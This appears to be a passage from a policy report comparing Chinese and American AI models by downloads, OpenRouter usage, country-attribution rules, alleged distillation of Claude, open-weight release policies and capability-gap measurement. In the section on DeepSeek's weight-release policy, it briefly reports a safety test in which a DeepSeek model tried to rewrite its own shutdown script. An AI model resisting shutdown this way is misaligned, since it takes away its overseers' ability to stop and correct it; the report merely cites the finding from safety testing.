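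Most downloads are of models far from the frontier. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has almost 7,000 times as many. Only about a fifth of that year's downloads in the annotated sample were of models that generate text. Image generators had a slightly larger share, as did models that sort text or convert it into numbers for search engines. A developer that offers many small models, as Alibaba does, will therefore do better in these counts than a developer that publishes a single very large model.

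Since the study, Alibaba's Qwen has passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. It did so in September 2025, and by January 2026 it had more than 700 million downloads, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads of all models over five years, so the 700 million probably includes many repeat downloads.

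Hugging Face's figures also leave out much of the activity inside China, where the authorities have blocked the site since 2023. Developers there can use mirrors or ModelScope, Alibaba's own library. The figures therefore probably understate the total use of Chinese models. But this omission matters little to the case for China, which depends on developers elsewhere building on its models.

### Derivative models

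Publishing a derivative takes more work than downloading a model, so it is better evidence that someone has used it. Stanford HAI reports that 63 percent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese origins. The chart behind this figure groups derivatives by where the base model came from, so an American who adapts Qwen adds to China's share. The brief calls them "Chinese fine-tuned or derivative models," which sounds as if Chinese developers made them all.

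The data come from the ATOM Project, a campaign for stronger American open models, so it has some interest in showing how far ahead China is. The chart also compares only American, European and Chinese base models, so the 63 percent may leave out derivatives of models from elsewhere. Still, CAISI found the same trend. According to an excerpt in Stanford HAI's brief, derivatives of Chinese models had outnumbered those of American models since February 2025. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

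Counting uploads gives a lot of weight to people who publish many versions. A hobbyist who compresses Qwen to ten different sizes in an afternoon can add ten derivatives, while a bank that spends six months adapting the same model to its own documents will probably keep the result private, so it won't be counted.

Licenses can also affect which models developers use. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research, but it released Qwen3 in 2025 under terms that let people modify and redistribute it freely, and DeepSeek did the same with R1. Meta makes people accept conditions before they can download Llama. Developers who want to publish their own version of a model have a reason to choose one with fewer restrictions, even if another is slightly better.

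### Tokens

Token counts come closer to measuring actual use, because a service counts tokens when a model reads or writes text. Most public figures come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. It offers both open and closed models, so its figures can be used to compare Chinese open models with closed American ones.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. It mostly covers November 2024 to November 2025. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in some weeks, and averaged 13.0 percent. Open models from other countries averaged 13.7 percent, and closed models from outside China about 70 percent.

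News reports often used the larger number. ARY News's *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) gave the average further down, but its headline presented the models' share on one platform in their best weeks as their share of AI use worldwide.

The average gives a quiet week in late 2024 as much weight as a much busier one a year later. Of the ten open-model developers whose models processed the most tokens over the year, the five Chinese ones accounted for about 23 trillion and the other five for about 10 trillion. Chinese models' share of the whole year's tokens was therefore probably well above 13 percent.

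Chinese models' share has grown greatly since then. Every week, Chinese business journalists add up the usage of the models in OpenRouter's ranking of the most-used models, and by their count Chinese models have led American ones since the week of April 27, 2026. The June figures come from Song (宋, 2026), *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*. September's are from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th Straight Week* (2026), and November's are from its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). October's are from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and the latest are from CNR's (央广网) *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026).

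| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Top-ranked Chinese models | Top-ranked American models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22–28 | 46.7 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| September 7–13 | 127 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| November 30–December 6 | 235 | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The national totals seem to include only the nine or ten most-used models, so they leave out at least a third of all tokens. In June, the top-ranked American models had 9 percent of tokens, but Song also cites the research firm Exponential View, which found that all models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 33 percent that month, down from 72 percent a year earlier. American use was probably spread over more models, most of which didn't make the list.

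Changes in the list can also look like changes in use. Chu reports that use of Chinese models grew by 51 percent, or about 29 trillion tokens, in a single week in October. The platform's total grew by only 6 trillion that week. Allowing for a small rise in the American figure, the total for models outside the list must therefore have fallen by about 26 trillion. Either users switched from other models to top-ranked Chinese ones, or some Chinese models moved onto the list and their existing use was added to the Chinese figure.

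China's lead on the platform does not depend on this problem, though. Even if every token in the remainder had gone to American models in the latest week, the American share would be only 42 percent.

OpenRouter's ranking by requests looks very different. A request is a single call to a model, however many tokens it involves. CNR reports that in the week to December 6, four American companies received 46.9 percent of text requests and four Chinese companies 43.9 percent. DeepSeek was first with 30.6 percent, followed by OpenAI with 21.4 and Google with 17.6.

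The two rankings differ because requests to Chinese models are longer on average. The average request on OpenRouter that week used about 29,000 tokens, or some 22,000 words. People rarely type that much, but a programming agent may send a large part of a project's code back to the model at every step. A few developers running such agents on a cheap model can process more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions. Much of this work may be simple. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, said that copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet doesn't require a highly capable model.

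### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who gets a model some other way, which Yicai Global says can be through developers' own paid interfaces, cloud platforms, companies' private servers or consumer apps. For example, the figures exclude ChatGPT's users and people who use DeepSeek's app in China.

The customers who remain are probably unusual in ways that favor Chinese models. Developers who want to compare many models or switch to a cheaper one have a good reason to use OpenRouter, while a company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because the service attracts users of models that are hard to get elsewhere. They had an interest in defending their own data, but the criticism seems fair.

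OpenRouter provides the best evidence that demand for Chinese models extends beyond China. In July 2026, American companies on the platform sent about 58 percent of their tokens to Chinese models, triple the share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* (2026). The share had briefly reached 63 percent at the start of July. In early 2025, it was below 10 percent, and American models had about 80 percent.

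These companies could have used American models through the same account, so Chinese models must be good enough, at their price, for a large amount of work. But OpenRouter's customers are a small, self-selected group, so this doesn't mean most American companies use Chinese models.

Open models as a whole overtook closed ones on the platform over the same period. The investor Tunguz found in a mid-2026 snapshot that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of tokens and closed models 30.9 percent, almost exactly the reverse of the 2025 average.

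Revenue has not kept pace with the use of open models. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of use in March to more than half. Longpre and colleagues cite November 2025 research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which predates this shift and found that closed models had 80 percent of use but 95 percent of revenue. By those figures, closed models earned almost five times as much per unit of use as open ones. Customers were evidently willing to pay much more for closed models on some tasks.

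China's rapid rise on OpenRouter is also a reason to doubt that its lead there will last. In the week to November 24, 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine. The ranking changed within months and could do so again, because developers can often switch models by changing a line of code.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the models that best retained their early users were American. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. DeepSeek's models had trouble keeping a stable group of users, though some returned after trying alternatives. These results are from 2025, and DeepSeek's newer models may do better. But the results are evidence against the idea that popularity automatically brings a lasting advantage, and the case for China depends on that idea.

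### Research papers and GitHub

Researchers often need a model whose weights they can study or retrain, so research papers offer another measure of how widely open models are used. In January 2026, The Deep View reported on a WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers. Llama was a key part of more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 papers by American authors. About 3 percent of the papers were collaborations between Chinese and American institutions.

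Going by the raw numbers, Chinese researchers appear to have relied on American models more than American researchers relied on Chinese ones. But there were also more Chinese authors at the conference. If each country's share of papers matched its share of authors in Carnegie's study, Llama appeared in about 4 percent of Chinese papers and Qwen in about 3 percent of American ones, a fairly small difference.

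It may also be out of date. Papers for the 2025 conference were due in May of that year, so researchers had chosen their models some time before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads. The counts also leave out how often researchers used models from their own country, so they can't show which family was more popular overall.

The United States has its clearest lead on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. Users can star a project to show approval or to find it again later. Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects on the site in its 2026 report. Among projects with at least ten stars, those based in the United States had the most stars, 30 million in total.

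Star counts are only loosely connected to the popularity of models. Adding a star takes little effort, and it stays until the user removes it, so older projects have had longer to collect them. Most of the projects counted are also tools for building or running models, not models themselves. The program vLLM, for example, started at the University of California, Berkeley, but many people use it to run the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek and may star it for that reason.

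GitHub data also omit code that Chinese developers share on domestic sites such as Gitee. As with ModelScope, this gap affects estimates of how much AI software China produces more than estimates of how many foreigners use it.

### How the measures rank the two countries

| What the measure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of newer models from Hugging Face | August 2024–August 2025 | China 17.1%, United States 15.8% |
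| New derivatives on Hugging Face | September 2025 | 63% built on Chinese models |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week to December 6, 2026 | China at least 58%, United States 9–42% |
| Text requests on OpenRouter, four companies from each country | Week to December 6, 2026 | United States 46.9%, China 43.9% |
| NeurIPS papers using the other country's models | 2025 conference | Llama in more than 100 Chinese papers, Qwen in more than 60 American ones |
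| Stars for AI projects on GitHub | Total in Stanford HAI's 2026 report | United States first |

Chinese open-weight models lead in downloads and in the number of derivative models. Neither count can include closed models, and most of the best American models are closed, so the counts in effect compare China's best models with America's second-best ones. They support the claim that Chinese companies make the most popular open models, but they don't measure how popular those models are compared with ChatGPT or Claude.

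Only OpenRouter measures open and closed models on the same scale, and the comparison there depends on the unit. Chinese models are far ahead of American ones in tokens and slightly behind in requests. They would probably be further behind in spending, since they are so much cheaper. Tokens are a reasonable guide to how much computing the models do, requests measure how often people or their programs use them, and spending is closer to what customers think the work is worth.

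Different measures of use can give conflicting results even for a single person. An American programmer might pay Anthropic directly for Claude and use it to plan the difficult parts of a project, but send the routine work to DeepSeek through OpenRouter, using 50 million tokens a week. She might also have downloaded a small Qwen model to her laptop and used it only once. The public data would show her using only Chinese models, although most of her money goes to an American company and she would probably miss Claude the most.

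## What it means for a model to be Chinese or American

Counting downloads, tokens or notable models by country requires a rule for assigning each model to a country. The choice of rule makes no difference for most famous models, such as Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek V4, which is Chinese. The rules give different results for models that one company builds from another's weights, and none of them accounts for distillation.

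### How the rules classify mixed models

The most common rule assigns a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Stanford HAI labels open-weight models this way. The rule works less well for companies that do research in several countries. A chart from Epoch AI in Stanford HAI's December 2025 brief labels some open models "UK/US," probably because Google has its headquarters in California and does much of its AI research in London.

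Epoch's list of notable models assigns each model to the countries where its authors work, so one model can count for two countries. Download counts start from the account that uploaded the files, so a repackaged copy may be credited to whoever repackaged it. Counts of derivative models, such as the one by CAISI, use the country of the base model.

R1 1776 is a Western product built on Chinese weights. Perplexity, a search company in San Francisco, released it in February 2025 after further training DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity published the new weights and offered the model to its customers.

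Chinese developers also build on American models. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model, but it also published smaller versions, and it made the largest of these by training Meta's Llama 3 on R1's answers. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists R1 as built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, which is true only of the smaller versions.

| Rule | Perplexity's R1 1776 | DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 |
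|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | American | Chinese |
| Authors' workplaces | American | Chinese |
| Account that uploaded the original | American | Chinese |
| Account that uploaded a copy, if an online group made it | International | International |
| Base model | Chinese | American |

R1 1776 is American by most of these rules, although DeepSeek did nearly all of the research and used nearly all of the compute. The base model's origin is therefore the best guide to which country can build such a model. But Perplexity decided how the model answers questions about Chinese politics and earned the money from its customers, so calling the model American makes more sense for questions about control or revenue.

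DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone build them into a commercial product. Perplexity said where its model came from, but a company selling a closed product doesn't have to. Counts of American products therefore probably include some that run on Chinese weights without their users knowing.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. If that output includes the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades for reinforcement learning.

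AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method." The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms.

A derivative starts from another model's weights, so outsiders can often recognize it by comparing the two models' weights. A distilled model can start from its developer's own weights and learn from the teacher model only through text, which makes its origin much harder to prove. A Chinese model may identify itself as Claude simply because its training data included some of the many Claude conversations on the internet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that officials had seen "watermarks" of American models inside Chinese ones, Axios reports. Those would be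 stronger evidence if they were deliberate and outsiders could check them.

Distillation is also a matter of degree. One model might have learned a few formatting habits from Claude, while another might have learned most of its programming skill that way, but both would count as fully Chinese under every rule in the table.

### What American companies alleged

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

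In April, the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses from Claude (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On September 8, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement," CyberScoop reports. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

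Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the most detailed public figures. It covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The daily averages here are calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
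| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. The increase since February could come from more distillation, better detection or both.

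An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude partly for ordinary engineering work, such as building the software environments in which it trains its models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

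If this is true, some of the use people attribute to Chinese models was really use of an American one. The effect on token counts would be tiny. At OpenRouter's average of about 29,000 tokens per request, 300,000 requests come to about 9 billion tokens, while OpenRouter handled 46.7 trillion in one week that June. The substitution could matter more for tests, because a tester who uses a company's paid interface can't be sure which model is answering. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published weights.

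Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence," using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI's separate complaints make it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, but OpenAI also competes with these companies.

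The evidence is weaker for the accusation that drew the most attention. On July 22, Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model at the time (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm the allegation either. It says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, a less capable line of models, and the only attempt to target Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

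### What the Chinese side answered

Most of the responses to the accusations came from officials and commentators. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed reported it, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June accusation.

China rejected the claims about Kimi K3 and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound."

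Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His comments defend the practice more than they deny it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven developers and said the company had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

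### How much distillation helps

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much distillation has improved any Chinese model. Anthropic wrote in February that the progress of the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on American models. In September it said its research had found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gave no figures and didn't describe the experiments. Tarun Chhabra's estimate that distillation had cut the American lead roughly in half also came from Anthropic.

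The number of exchanges can't settle the question. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, according to Luong. But most of those 36 trillion would have been ordinary text for pre-training. Post-training needs far less data, and a few billion tokens of expert reasoning could make a model much better at writing software.

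Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test of how much Chinese models depend on Claude. The company said in October that, according to early results, the safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models depend heavily on Claude, their progress should slow in 2027. But new American limits on access to computing power could delay models from Zhipu and Moonshot at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a slowdown. Chinese companies could also switch to distilling other American models.

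### Why open-weight rankings favor China

A country that publishes its best models can lead a ranking of open-weight models even if it is far behind a country that keeps its best models closed. Suppose country B publishes all its models, and the best three score 90, 85 and 80. Country A publishes only one model, which scores 75, and keeps its best model closed. Country B takes the top three places in the open-weight ranking, even if country A's closed model scores far above 90.

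| Score of A's closed model | Who has the best model | Open-weight ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | B, by 10 points | B, B, B, A |
| 92 | A, by 2 points | B, B, B, A |
| 150 | A, by 60 points | B, B, B, A |

The open-weight ranking is the same in every row, so it can't show which country has the best model. It does show that country B's best model scores at least 90, which is useful if people doubt that B can build good models at all.

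Stanford HAI found that in December 2025, 22 Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Arena. But closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI ranked slightly above every Chinese model there.

The number 22 also exaggerates China's lead among open models. Only five companies made the 22 models, 15 of which were versions from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The best was rated 74 points above gpt-oss-120b, so voters would prefer its answer about 60 percent of the time. Only three of the 22 scored higher than the OpenAI model on the Artificial Analysis index.

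A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was among the strongest open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but ranked only twelfth among all models on the Artificial Analysis index.

Open-weight rankings can understate China's ability too, because some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, as ByteDance did with Dola-Seed 2.0.

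### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Publishing weights lets a little-known company reach users around the world at low cost. Luong describes a feedback loop like Huang's, in which wide adoption also improves the models. A Chinese company may also give up less revenue than an American one would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. Alibaba can earn money from free models by renting out the computers that run them. Stanford HAI is unsure whether such strategies will last.

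Openness also helps with trust. A foreign company may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. DeepSeek argues that open weights let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Researchers also gain credibility from publishing models. Once some companies release good models for free, others find it harder to charge for theirs. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

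Another reason is the chip shortage. When Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve K3, it could still let other organizations run the model on their own hardware.

The Chinese government's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made adoption of AI across the economy a central goal, and Luong reports that Beijing subsidizes access to models. Stanford HAI judges that state support has played a substantial role in the success of open models but is not the only cause. ByteDance's closed model suggests that companies can still choose whether to release their models openly. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has turned to it because it lacks chips.

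### American open-weight models

Leading American companies have more to lose by giving their models away. Customers pay a premium for the best model, and that revenue must cover enormous spending on data centers. Luong adds that the companies' advantage comes partly from training methods and data they guard as trade secrets, and that keeping the weights private helps protect it. A competitor with the weights could also distill the model as much as it liked, without fake accounts. Anthropic also cites safety as a reason for caution.

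In the United States, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all publish some open-weight models, but OpenAI and Google keep their flagships closed. Meta was the main exception for years, but Luong cites reports from late 2025 that it might keep its next flagship closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K2, which came out a month earlier, has a trillion. In late 2026, the leading open-weight models were still Chinese. Many American companies signed the July letter calling for a strong American open ecosystem, but this didn't commit them to publishing their own best models.

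### Signs that Chinese companies may hold weights back

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that could stop it from releasing the weights of its most capable models. Some early reports said only that the document was attributed to DeepSeek, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to the file on the company's website.

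DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the best closed ones. It will do this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek can publish them |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model | Further analysis, safety measures and approval |
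| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

A model that DeepSeek approves for its website won't automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek will also test open-weight candidates without the protections it adds to its online service, since people who download a model can run it without them. In tests by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without these protections and 12 percent of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

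DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but the policy is too new to know how strictly it will apply the conditions. The lower threshold depends on what others have released, so a competitor's release could also allow DeepSeek to publish a model it had withheld. If DeepSeek held back a model in January and Moonshot published a more capable one in March, DeepSeek could then release its own.

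The policy would affect open-weight rankings most if China caught up. For example, a DeepSeek model that was among the best at hacking might stay closed, and the rankings would then leave out China's best model as well as America's.

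## Measuring the capability gap

In April 2026, Stanford HAI reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. On May 1, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. The two findings don't really contradict each other, since Stanford used people's votes on models' answers and CAISI used tasks that a model either solves or fails. Both figures are converted from the test results, and other reasonable conversions give very different numbers.

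### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, where a user types in a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess organizations use to rank players. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends on their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

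In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, so P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ 1.80. Voters would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, and a rating of zero doesn't mean that a model has no ability. Arena could add any constant to every rating, which would change the percentage but not any prediction.

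| Constant added | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Chance that voters prefer the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| +1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |

A 56 percent win rate is close to even, but the gap on hard questions could be much larger. Suppose that four fifths of prompts are so easy that both models answer well and voters split evenly. If the American model wins 80 percent of the votes on the remaining fifth, it wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent overall. Its lead on the hard prompts would be about 240 rating points.

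Percentages make more sense for tests that count solved tasks, because zero means a model solved nothing. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 6 percent gap in June may come from such a test, since *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentions it together with LiveBench, a benchmark with objective answers. A small percentage gap can still be misleading near the top of the scale. If one model solves 96 of 100 tasks and another solves 90, the second solves about 6 percent fewer but fails two and a half times as often.

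### How CAISI gets from tasks to months

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for school exams. A student who passes a hard question has shown more than one who passes an easy question, so the method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

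p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, p is 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, but it compares a model with a task rather than with another model.

CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to an Elo-like scale. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460 ÷ 200), or about 12 times, as high as DeepSeek's. In later reports, CAISI says the odds increase tenfold every 400 points, which makes the factor 14.

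| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 60% |
| 50% | About 93% |
| 90% | About 99% |

The models differ most on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves only sometimes. A typical benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, so their total scores differ by less than the factor of 12 suggests. Dividing 460 by 800, as Stanford did with Arena's ratings, would give a gap of 58 percent, but that figure is no more meaningful than the 2.7 percent.

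To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model about as capable as V4. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

### The tests behind the eight months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table leaves out GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that CAISI used mainly to compare costs.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
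|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
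| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Almost all of the gap comes from CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, three tests on which GPT-5.5 leads V4 by an average of 35 percentage points. Its average lead on the other six is 4 points, and on several of those both models score too high for the test to distinguish them.

Two of these three tests are held-out, so it is hard for developers to prepare a model for them. One is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used a set of them that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The third test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI calls it a public benchmark, so V4's poor result there suggests that it is weaker at hacking, in addition to any problem it has with unfamiliar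 tests.

DeepSeek's own results make V4 look about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek chose its benchmarks and CAISI found the largest differences on ones that DeepSeek had not reported. The choice of tests therefore accounts for six of the eight months.

CAISI's weighting also affects the result. It gives the five domains equal weight and splits each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Going by the nine tests alone, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive each count for a fifth of the result and PortBench for a tenth. V4 did badly on these three tests, which together make up half the result. They would make up a third if all nine benchmarks counted equally.

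In July, CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found Zhipu's June model about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, or six months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, and did clearly better only on the hacking challenges. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added another hacking test. China's lag probably shrank by less than two months between the two reports, because part of the apparent change came from the different tests.

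In its May evaluation, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months." This describes a steady lag, not the widening gap that some coverage reported. If anything, the July result suggests that the gap is narrowing.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Outsiders can't check a private test. PortBench could have faulty tasks or favor habits that American models happen to share, and DeepSeek would have no way to show it. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. No solution is complete, but several private tests from different organizations are better than one.

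Private tests also don't always favor American models. Artificial Analysis keeps all the tasks in its AA-Briefcase benchmark secret; they imitate office work with thousands of input files. In July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's model scored 1,543 on the benchmark, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. By the Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's only 54 percent of the time. Moonshot's April model, Kimi K2.6, scored 727 points lower than K3.

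CAISI is also an American agency grading its country's competitors, though it took precautions, such as using a prompt that Zhipu recommended for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Using it was fair to Zhipu, but the difference shows how much a tester could lower a score through settings that readers rarely notice.

The best reply to the charge of national bias comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government and relies heavily on public benchmarks for its index. Like CAISI, Epoch found DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.2 points) roughly as good as GPT-5 (150.0), which came out eight and a half months earlier. Its scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 are also close, at 152.0 and 153.3. CAISI's private tests and political position therefore can't be the main reason for its result.

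Epoch's data do suggest that V4 may not have been China's best model. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, a slightly higher score of 151.0. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) also ranked K2.6 above V4, by 54 points to 52, with GPT-5.5 at 60. The differences are small, but if CAISI had tested K2.6, it might have reported a lag of six or seven months instead of eight.

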